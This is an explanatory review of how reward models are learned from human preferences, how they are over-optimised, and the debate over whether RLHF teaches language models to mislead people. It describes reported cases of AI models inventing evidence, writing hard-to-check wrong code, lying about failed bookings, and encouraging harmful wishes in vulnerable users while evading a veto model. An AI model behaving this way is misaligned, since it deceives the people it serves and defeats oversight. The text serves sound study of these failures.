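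Under this penalty, the best policy π(y) is exactly proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). If one answer scores 3 points more than another, its probability relative to the other's is multiplied by about 20 when β = 1 and by about 400 when β = 0.5. A smaller β therefore means more optimisation pressure.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses this form to do without a separate reward model. Rearranging it gives the reward r(y) as β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, which can then be computed from the probabilities that π and π₀ give to the answers. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons, without reinforcement learning or generating new answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues,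 2024) groups DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. All three still learn from people's choices, including mistaken ones.

### What inconsistent labels do to the scores

Suppose people would prefer one answer to another 95% of the time, but misclicks and inattention flip 20% of the labels at random. The first answer then wins with probability 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. The fitted reward gap between the two answers falls from log(0.95/0.05), about 2.9, to log(0.77/0.23), about 1.2.

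| True preference | True gap | Preference after 20% flips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 56% | 0.2 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 65% | 0.6 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 77% | 1.2 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 80% | 1.4 |

With enough data, the reward model still ranks the answers correctly at any flip rate below one half. But the largest score gaps shrink the most, and no gap here can exceed 1.4, however bad the worse answer is. This matters because a policy trains on its average score. Suppose a habit slightly improves nine answers in ten, so that 60% of people prefer the new version, but ruins the tenth so badly that 99.9% of people reject it. Over ten answers, the habit gains 3.6 points and loses 6.9 on the true gaps. On the fitted gaps it gains about 2.2 and loses 1.4, so training would reinforce it, even though the flips favour neither answer.

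How common such noise is depends on the dataset. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, are noise. Their own theory is fairly reassuring about it. They consider two kinds of prompt that call for opposite answers, and assume that a model's internal representations of the two kinds form separate clusters. If the clusters are far enough apart and there are enough comparisons, DPO and its relatives still learn to pick the right answer almost every time, at flip rates up to a little below 50%. The margin below 50% shrinks roughly as √(log N/N) with N comparisons. If the clusters overlap, the number of comparisons needed rises steeply. Im and Li count only whether the model prefers the right answer, so their result doesn't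 protect the size of the gaps. (Some training losses try to correct for flips, at a price.)

Their main theorem also assumes the same flip rate everywhere, but judges are likely to mislabel confusing answers more often. Suppose two answers are equally bad, and careful judges would prefer a good answer to either of them 95% of the time. Hurried judges mislabel 5% of the comparisons with the plain bad answer and 40% of those with the confusing one. The good answer then wins 90.5% of its comparisons with the plain answer and 59% of those with the confusing one. A reward model fitted to these comparisons scores the plain answer 2.3 points below the good one and the confusing answer only 0.4 points below. The confusing answer therefore scores 1.9 points higher than the plain one only because it is harder to judge.

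### Preferences that go in a circle

A single score per answer cannot represent a cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 75% of the time. To match these preferences, the preferred answer in each pair would have to score 1.1 higher than the other. But the three gaps must add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so the reward model predicts 50% for every pair instead of 75%.

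Tversky's student shows the effect with real choices. The student usually preferred gamble a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but also e to a. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these five comparisons predicts that the student picks the preferred gamble between 43% and 53% of the time, although the student actually did so at least 75% of the time in every pair. The model gets the preference between a and b backwards, predicting that the student picks a 43% of the time, when the true figure was 75%.

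When preferences form a cycle, the scores also depend on which pairs the developers collected. If nobody had compared C with A in the first example, the fitted scores would rank A above B and B above C, with A 2.2 points ahead of C. A policy trained on these scores would give A, although people who saw both would usually choose C.

### Judges with different criteria

Most disagreement in RLHF data probably comes from people wanting different things, not from individuals with circular preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity, instructions or mood.

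A Bradley–Terry fit provably combines such judges' choices by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. The reward model ranks each answer by its average chance of beating another answer picked at random. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

The Borda count has some odd properties. Suppose three of five judges rank three answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

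| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B wins | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C wins | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to B, but B scores higher because everyone prefers B to C. Without C in the data, A would have scored higher. Judges can also gain by lying under this rule. If the three who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that paid judges therefore have a reason to lie if they care how the model turns out.

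Their own example is a chatbot that advises school-leavers on American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students with low incomes. To put invented numbers on it, let the information be worth 10 to the 20% who need it and −1 to everybody else. On average it is worth 1.2 per user, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of comparisons go against it, and the reward model marks it down by 1.4 points. No cleverer method could fix this from the comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any learning method there is some population of judges whose average valuations it gets in the wrong order, even with unlimited data. A comparison records which answer a person preferred and not by how much. (The fit does rank answers by their average value when the hidden context adds the same kind of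 independent noise to every answer.)

The same arithmetic applies when some judges are more careful than others. If 30% of them check the facts and the rest go by tone, a confident wrong answer beats a cautious right one 70% of the time and scores 0.85 points higher. The careful judges saw the error, but the reward model cannot distinguish their choices from the others.

In the HH-RLHF dataset, people judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then gave them pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into harmful output. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer for 52% of the prompts, the one trained on harmlessness for 4%, and the one trained on both for 25%.

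One proposed remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that judges disagree about the answer or that the criteria conflict. In one version, scoring each answer by the bottom of its range cut the rate of harmful choices to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. This works if the criteria conflict in the data. If every judge favours confident prose, the range for a confidently written answer will be narrow but too high.

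### Scores that rise while quality falls

The problems so far all concern how well the scores fit. Gao and colleagues tested how far one can optimise the scores before the outputs get worse, and their experiment is still the standard one. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these labels. A policy then optimised a smaller model's score, and the researchers tracked how the gold model scored the resulting answers.

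The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model (this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty). The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β how soon the errors take over. In best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

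With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 candidates, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations of the gold score. At 60,000 candidates the gain has fallen only to 1.16, so someone who uses best-of-n wastes a lot of computation before doing much damage. The researchers chose the formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then successfully predicted the results for 60,000. The version for reinforcement learning is less certain and can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

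If the reward model's errors were independent and normally distributed, as in the selection formula, the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign of extremal Goodhart, in which the policy produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

Larger reward models delayed the decline, and β shrank smoothly as the number of parameters grew. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Quadrupling the number of comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but training on the same comparisons four times brought none.

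Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training. Both peaked at nearly the same divergence, and the gap between the learned reward and the gold score was almost the same for both. This is mildly good news, but only two sizes were compared.

At any given divergence, policies trained with the KL penalty had no better gold scores than policies trained without it, so the penalty helped about as much as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

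The most important limitation here is that the gold model is both the judge and the standard of quality. The curves therefore measure the reward model's errors in predicting the judge, but not the judge's own errors. If people had been the judges, the gold curve would have shown their approval, and true quality could have peaked much earlier than approval. The gold model was also perfectly consistent, which no person is. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation and give the robot hand as an example of what their set-up misses.

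### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao's team found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL divergence and M the number of comparisons, they prove that the average gain in true reward can be at most

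σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term has a simple explanation. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of that many draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. A reward model cannot lead the policy to anything better, because nobody has compared anything better. They also show how to choose comparisons so that the gain comes within a constant factor of the limit.

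The formula implies that the useful divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons adds only about 0.7 nats.

To test this, they had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. They then recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 candidates. This peak closely followed the square root of log M, which grows by only 40% as the number of comparisons, M, rises from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well, so the square root is less certain than the finding that the peak grows slowly.

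Aouad and colleagues then added random noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. The same pattern appeared, though the fit was a little looser. This agrees with Im and Li's finding that random flips are tolerable, but it has the same limitation, because the noise depended on nothing in the answers except how close they were in quality. The gold standard was again a model. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and they leave tests with human preferences and real policy training to future work.

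### Direct and repeated training

Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained language models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven penalty strengths, and GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. As the divergence grew, the share of comparisons the models won rose and then fell. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well, though a quadratic in d fitted it about equally well. With weak penalties, the models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

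The smallest models, with 1 billion parameters, got worse almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, hardly got worse under IPO. Training exploited length, most strongly in the small models. But correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so training also exploited something other than length.

DPO's loss only requires the winner's probability to rise relative to the loser's, which probably explains part of this. In practice both often fall, and since probabilities add up to one, what they lose must go to answers that no judge has compared. Rafailov and colleagues found that quality improved at first while the winners' probabilities fell, and got worse only when they fell further.

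A natural response is iterated RLHF, in which developers collect fresh human comparisons of the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Gao's team had calculated that splitting the same distance d into k rounds should add β × d × log k to the final gold score, so each further round would help less than the one before. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four rounds with small language models and a larger reward model as the judge. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. In the first round, policies that moved more than about 200 nats from the original policy became worse than it. By the fourth, policies restarted from the original stayed better than it even at that distance.

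How the rounds were run made a large difference. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Averaging the scores of successive reward models helped little when the models were small, though ensembles can also help detect exploitation. Restarting the policy from its original state in every round was safest. Policies carried over from the previous round tended not to recover from over-optimisation, because their answers had lost much of their variety and a better reward model had little to choose from.

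Restarting also makes the experiment differ from Gao's calculation, which assumes that the distances covered in each round add up. The flattening has the shape that the calculation predicts, but it doesn't really test the calculation. In both cases the new labels came from a judge that was right by definition, whereas human judges would pass on their shared mistakes in every round.

### Why accuracy is a weak guide

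Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. If the model's errors were independent and normally distributed, accuracy alone would determine the fraction in the selection formula, the part of a gain in score that reflects real quality. That fraction would equal sin²(π × (accuracy − ½)), so half the gain would be real at 75% accuracy and about nine tenths at 90%.

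In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024, not the group that studied student programmers) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained on it. They made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, then treated each in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies for it. For each of the 90 pairings, they compared a policy trained on the proxy with one trained on the gold model. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

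The paper calls this relationship weak, which seems a bit harsh for 0.75. The more serious finding is that policies differed a lot even when their reward models were about equally accurate. With one of the ten models as the gold standard, quality hardly dropped under strong selection, but with another it dropped for nearly every imitation. Developers usually have to choose between reward models with similar accuracy, which is when accuracy is least useful.

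One reason is that accuracy is an average over ordinary pairs of answers, while optimisation depends on the few answers at the top. In line with this, Wen, Lou and colleagues found that the best test pairs for reinforcement learning had a top-ranked winner and a mid-ranked loser. For best-of-n, a weaker form of optimisation, pairs from further down the ranking worked better. Collecting five answers per prompt instead of two helped slightly. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between the accuracy of a policy's implicit reward and how often its summaries won. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

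In all these studies, the test labels came from the gold standard itself. When the labels come from people, accuracy has a further flaw, because a reward model can score higher by repeating their mistakes. Suppose that on 15 pairs in every 100, judges reliably pick the worse answer because it sounds more confident. A reward model that measured true quality perfectly would agree with them 85% of the time. One that had also learned their preference for confident-sounding answers would agree 100% of the time, and a developer who chose between the two by accuracy would use the second to train the policy.

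## Does training on human feedback make models better at fooling people?

A policy can exploit a reward model without fooling people, who may reject its outputs at a glance. To test whether training makes a policy better at fooling people, researchers need to compare how human judges evaluate its outputs before and after training, on tasks with known answers.

Wen and colleagues ran such a test and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025. They concluded that RLHF had made their models more convincing but hardly any better at the tasks. At ICLR in 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training set-up may explain much of this result.

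Wen and colleagues call the effect *U-Sophistry*, with U for "unintended". Earlier researchers had made models misleading on purpose, for example by telling them to deceive or training them to write sabotaged code. Wen and colleagues claimed that ordinary RLHF also produces misleading outputs, without anyone intending it. Much of the dispute is about whether the RLHF they used was ordinary.

### Two tasks and three rewards

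The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The policy had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a collection of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

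Both policies were small language models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. For reading, the researchers tried two rewards. The *task-specific* reward came from a model trained to predict people's verdicts on similar arguments in an earlier study. The *general* reward came from a model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.

For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, the judges had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem. This reward's correlation with the judges' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one judge and another, and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness.

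Human judges assessed the outputs afterwards. Thirty-five readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. A trial stage had removed ten of the 45 readers and half of the 20 programmers first hired, some for careless work or for agreeing with whatever the model argued. Judges earned more for correct verdicts.

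### What happened to the judges

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Judges who made more errors after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |

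Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. If it had not changed at all, the split of the extra approvals between right and wrong outputs could be calculated from the changes in approvals and evaluator errors. Each additional approval adds an error if the output is wrong and removes one if it is right. The rise in wrong approvals would therefore be half the sum of the two changes, and the rise in right approvals would be half the difference.

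For programming, this gives about 14 more wrong programs approved per 100 and no additional right ones. For the general reading reward, it gives about eight more wrong answers and one more right one. With the task-specific reward, the judges approved about 11 more wrong answers and five fewer right ones, so training also made right answers harder to recognise.

With two options to choose from, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The readers did not do much better than chance even before the model was trained on human feedback, which is unsurprising because a passage of that length takes about 15 minutes to read.

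The judges put no less effort into checking the trained policy's output. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The rise in individual judges' error rates was statistically clear for reading (p = 0.003 with either reward) but borderline for programming (p = 0.049), which had only ten judges.

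Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness, and had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. This is evidence that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused the earlier problems.

### How wrong outputs won approval

Wen and colleagues compared the judges' written reasons for their verdicts with the policy's outputs. On reading questions, the policy invented evidence both before and after training, but the trained version did it better. In one case, it used made-up economic statistics to argue for a wrong answer about open-access journals, and these convinced the judge. It also picked out genuine sentences that seemed to support a wrong answer. The untrained policy sometimes started by defending one option and ended by defending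 the other, which made its faulty reasoning easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their fallacies were subtler.

The trained policy's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a judge wrote, even though the policy had never been trained on those tests. The untrained policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test. The trained policy also used fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that a reader can check separately) and more tangled loops and conditions. It was less likely to make the errors that judges look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

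In one pair of wrong programs, the untrained policy's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests and the trained policy's passed only 26.8%, yet the judge rejected the first and approved the second. In another pair, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the tests and the untrained policy's passed none. The judge was wrong to approve the trained policy's program, although it was the better of the two. Counting a program as correct only if it passes every test misses this kind of improvement.

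### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on the experiment. When they ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward, the learned reward again rose and accuracy again fell slightly. But each trained policy also gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model Wen and colleagues had released answered B in 88.5% of cases, which they had not known.

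A possible explanation is in the code, which cut each passage off after roughly 480 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave the full and shortened passages to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked whether the shortened one was still enough to settle the question. GPT-4o classified 88.6% of the shortened training passages and 86.4% of the shortened validation passages as insufficient. It makes mistakes, but it answered 92% to 95% of the questions correctly from the full text, so these figures are probably not far off.

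The reward model received no passage at all. It scored an argument from the question, the two options and the argument itself, so it had no way to check a quotation or a fact. A policy that cannot find the right answer, trained on a reward that cannot recognise it, can gain only by sounding more convincing. (In the threshold model of obscurity, a low chance of being right is also what makes obscurity pay.)

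Chandna and colleagues say that the paper mentions none of this. That is slightly overstated in the case of the reward model, because an appendix table omits the passage from the reward model's inputs for the reading task. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so a reader could easily have assumed that the lists of inputs were abbreviated.

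### What the retraining showed

Chandna and colleagues then retrained the policy with the general reward and three changes. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can take in much longer texts. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering instead of afterwards. Finally, they ran an *ablation*, which undoes one change to see what difference it made. They kept the new model and prompts but removed the passages again.

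| Run | Model and prompts | Passages | Accuracy after training | Reward rose while accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Original | Cut or missing | About 50% | Yes |
| Ablation | New | Cut or missing | Near chance | No |
| All changes | New | Full | 72% | No |

With all three changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Since accuracy stayed near chance in the ablation, the full passages must explain most of the gain. This is good evidence against one part of the original conclusion, the claim that RLHF does not improve correctness on this task.

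The evidence about reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues define here as the reward rising while accuracy falls, is less clear. They attribute it entirely to the missing information, but the hacking had already disappeared in the ablation, where the information was still missing. Either the new model or the new prompts must have been enough to stop it. No run tested these separately, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days. The researchers reply that a result that vanishes after either change is fragile anyway, and this seems right.

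The new prompts may have affected the result as well as making the set-up realistic. They describe a checker that compares each quotation with the story and marks it as verified or unverified, and they instruct the reward model not to trust unverified ones. If the checker was running during the ablation, the reward model could have penalised invented quotations without access to the story. Inventing evidence was one of the main tactics in the original experiment, so the checker alone could have prevented the hacking.

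Their definition of hacking is also narrow because it excludes cases where the reward rises while accuracy stays at 50%. Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while correctness stayed flat, so an ablation with flat accuracy could still contain this effect.

Chandna and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their work. They had no human judges, so they could not measure false positive rates. They inspected only the programming code, and they did not retrain with the task-specific reward, though they expect it to have the same problems. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on users' own feedback.

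### The reply

Wen and colleagues replied in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say they built flaws into the rewards on purpose to imitate flawed human supervision. They still call the deception of the human judges unintended, because they never instructed the policies to deceive or rewarded deception directly. They argue that any RLHF system has a reward that a policy can exploit, and that this alone should not put an experiment in the same class as those that train models to deceive. They describe their work as a *model organism*, a deliberately simplified case made for study, and regard intention as a matter of degree.

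They also defend the set-up as realistic. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check every claim against a long article. Earlier studies of supervision had also given judges less information than the model they were judging. They defend shortening the passages by pointing out that common training software truncates texts and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones.

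The point about judges has some force, since three minutes is too short to read the passage. But the human judges in the experiment could at least look up a quotation, unlike the reward model. According to Chandna and colleagues, the judges in one of the earlier studies also had help, such as a debate between two sides or a tool that verified quotations. The defence of truncation is weaker, because hurried judges are a reason to give less information to the reward model but not to the policy. A company might well shorten its training texts to save money, but it would have little reason to keep asking questions that can't be answered from the shortened texts.

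A commenter on the LessWrong version objects that the paper presented its set-up as natural and that papers citing it understood it that way. The paper does say it studies a standard RLHF pipeline, so the "model organism" description narrows its claim considerably.

### What survives on reading questions

Nobody has challenged the results from human readers. After the policy was trained with either reward, readers accepted many more of its wrong answers. The policy had learned its arguments from a reward model, but they also persuaded people who had the passage and were paid for correct judgements. This was not guaranteed, because the arguments could have raised the reward model's scores without persuading people.

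The surviving finding is that when a model mostly has to guess, training it on a reward assigned without a way to check facts makes it better at persuading hurried readers of wrong answers. Some real uses resemble this. For example, a chatbot may get a question it cannot answer from a user who has no way to check the reply.

This evidence does not support the claim about standard RLHF. In the one setting that anyone has retrained, the policy learned to answer correctly when it had the passage, reaching 72% accuracy. Whether its remaining wrong answers also became more convincing is unknown, because no human judged them.

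### What survives on programming

The programming result is more reliable, because truncation affected only about a third of the problem statements. The code also limited programs to 384 tokens, so a longer program could lose its ending and fail. That would favour short, dense programs over ones divided into readable parts. Chandna and colleagues think this may explain some of the effect, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if it explained most of it.

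The policies trained on correctness support that view. They probably had the same length limit, which should have made their programs equally hard to judge. Instead, the judges became more confident and better calibrated, and the false positive rate rose much less.

Training can also make a model's work harder to check even when no fallible judge is involved. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, rewarded a model only for correct answers to school maths problems, and people with limited time then found its solutions harder to evaluate. Some of the tangled code in Wen and colleagues' experiment may have a similar cause, though results from the policies they trained for correctness suggest that it was not the main one.

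A more basic reservation is that the programming experiment did not use a reward learned from people. The researchers rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, which produced programs that were better at passing easy tests, including those the judges wrote. This is exploitation in the sense used here, because approval rose through the judges' errors, and it can realistically happen when people check code with a few simple inputs. But it relied on nothing about people except that their tests are simple, so "learning to mislead humans" somewhat overstates the result.

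### Later studies

Experiments in which the policy has all the relevant information would answer the main objection to the reading result, and *RLHS* comes close to this. Its chatbot advised simulated customers choosing between three products. The chatbot always had a table of the products' features, though the table sometimes left a feature unspecified. Customers could learn about the features only by asking the chatbot. A larger language model played the customer and judged the conversation as soon as it ended.

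During training, the customers' satisfaction rose steadily while the value of their purchases fell sharply. The researchers scored an outcome −1 if the customer bought a product that lacked what they needed and 0 if they bought nothing, and the average score ended up below zero. In one example, the chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the products had it, when neither did. The same pattern appeared with the newer Llama 3 in restaurant recommendations and course advice.

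So this can happen even when the policy has enough information. It is enough that the judge cannot check the policy's claims and gives a verdict before learning how the purchase turned out. But the judges in training were simulated, and people took part only in a later user study that compared RLHF with the paper's alternative to it.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that satisfaction and misleading language rose together. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses in its shopping test received the top rating, and all four kinds of misleading language it tracked became more frequent. The increases were smaller on political questions, where weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. These figures measure how the model wrote, not how many people believed something false.

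Kirchner and colleagues provide better evidence that what fools a model can also fool people. They trained a "sneaky" policy to write wrong solutions that a smaller model would accept. As training continued, human judges also became less accurate at evaluating its solutions. Because the policy was trained to deceive, this result doesn't show whether ordinary training produces deception, but it makes it more believable that fooling the reward model carried over to fooling human judges in Wen and colleagues' results.

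None of these studies repeats the original measurement with a newer model and the training faults fixed. In that measurement, people judged wrong outputs from before and after ordinary RLHF.

### An experiment that would settle it

The effects of the three changes in the retraining need to be separated. A new experiment could use one model that can handle long texts, with the same prompts and no quotation checker in any run, and vary only who receives the passage.

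| | Reward model has the passage | Reward model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy has the passage** | Ordinary RLHF, the disputed case | A policy that can answer, a judge that cannot check |
| **Policy has a fragment** | A policy that must guess, a judge that can check | Close to the original experiment |

The reward model should learn from the verdicts of people who had the passage and three minutes, so that it picks up the errors such judges make. New judges from the same pool would assess the outputs. If Chandna and colleagues are right, the false positive rate should rise mainly in the bottom right cell. If it also rises in the top left, RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing even when the policy has what it needs to be right, which would support Wen and colleagues' broader claim.

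In *Position*, which Fluri co-wrote, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) call for more controls of this kind in studies of misbehaving models. They found that training a model on harmless but unusual text made about 5% of its coherent answers count as misaligned. A policy trained on correctness for the same length of time would show how much of any rise comes from further training alone.

The experiment would need more questions than the original. Detecting a ten-point rise in the false positive rate with 80% power would require judges to assess about 390 wrong answers from each version of the policy. If both versions must be wrong on the same questions, and the trained policy is right 72% of the time, the experiment would need at least 1,400 questions. Mixing in an equal number of right answers, so that judges cannot succeed by rejecting everything, brings the judging time to about 78 hours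 per cell. Two cells would therefore take about as long as Wen and colleagues' whole human study, which took 150 hours.

The programming experiment would be easier to fix. Researchers could keep the two-test reward, give the policy complete problem statements and enough room for its programs, and hire more than ten judges. A second run with a reward learned from judges' verdicts would show whether the effect depends on using the two easiest tests as the reward.

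## What happens when users' own approval is the reward?

Wen and colleagues paid their judges more for correct verdicts, and the judges had no personal interest in the answers. By contrast, a user who clicks the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply is rating a conversation about her own problem, and she may have hoped for a particular answer before she asked. She hasn't been told what a good answer looks like and isn't paid to be right. Companies still have reasons to train on these clicks, because users supply them for free and satisfied users come back, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

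Users also differ from annotators in how much they reveal. A policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so training can reinforce only those tricks that work on annotators in general. A user describes herself in the conversation, and some chatbots keep notes about her from earlier ones. (The crowdworkers who produced Anthropic's HH-RLHF data fall in between, because they held their own conversations with the model.)

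Suppose that encouraging a harmful plan earns a reward of +1 from 2% of users and −1 from everyone else. A policy that encourages the plan with all users would average −0.96 per conversation. Now suppose some users give a clue, such as a remark about how much they depend on the chatbot. Encouraging the plan with only those users earns a positive average reward if more than half of them belong to the 2%, which requires the clue to be more than 49 times as common among the 2% as among other users.

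### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether training finds such clues. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety, and used language models to play the users and rate the replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, selected those with especially good or bad ratings, and trained the Llama model to produce more like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer, whereas DPO needs a pair of answers to compare.

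They built four settings, each with a flaw in how users gave feedback.

| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish and even advise on carrying it out |
| Booking | No mention of an error that the user could not see | To claim that the booking had worked, or to put the user off booking |
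| Advice | A pleasant experience after a harmful choice | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards the choice |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, apart from some of its advice. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

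The booking setting resembles Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden installation error, except that the deception came from training a real language model. In the therapy setting, the simulated user could see the whole reply and liked it, so nothing had to be hidden.

Most people who talk to a therapist would not reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users "gameable". The background text described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful wishes in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A written description is a much stronger clue than most real users would give, and it easily passes the 49-to-1 threshold. But the researchers report that the policy still learned to target these users when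 the text did not call them gullible.

### Safeguards that failed

One safeguard, mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training, had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

Another mitigation was to have a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before the policy trained on them. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked reliably. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The veto model was worse at recognising this. In the therapy and politics settings, the veto model removed most of the harmful conversations, but the policy still became harmful after training only on borderline conversations that had passed.

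Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity detected little of the misbehaviour. Scores often hardly changed after training, and did not change at all when only 2% of the therapy users were gameable. Misbehaviour towards 2% of users can move an average over all users by at most two points, and a test that includes no such users will miss it completely. Adding the safety data improved the test results without making the therapy policy much less harmful.

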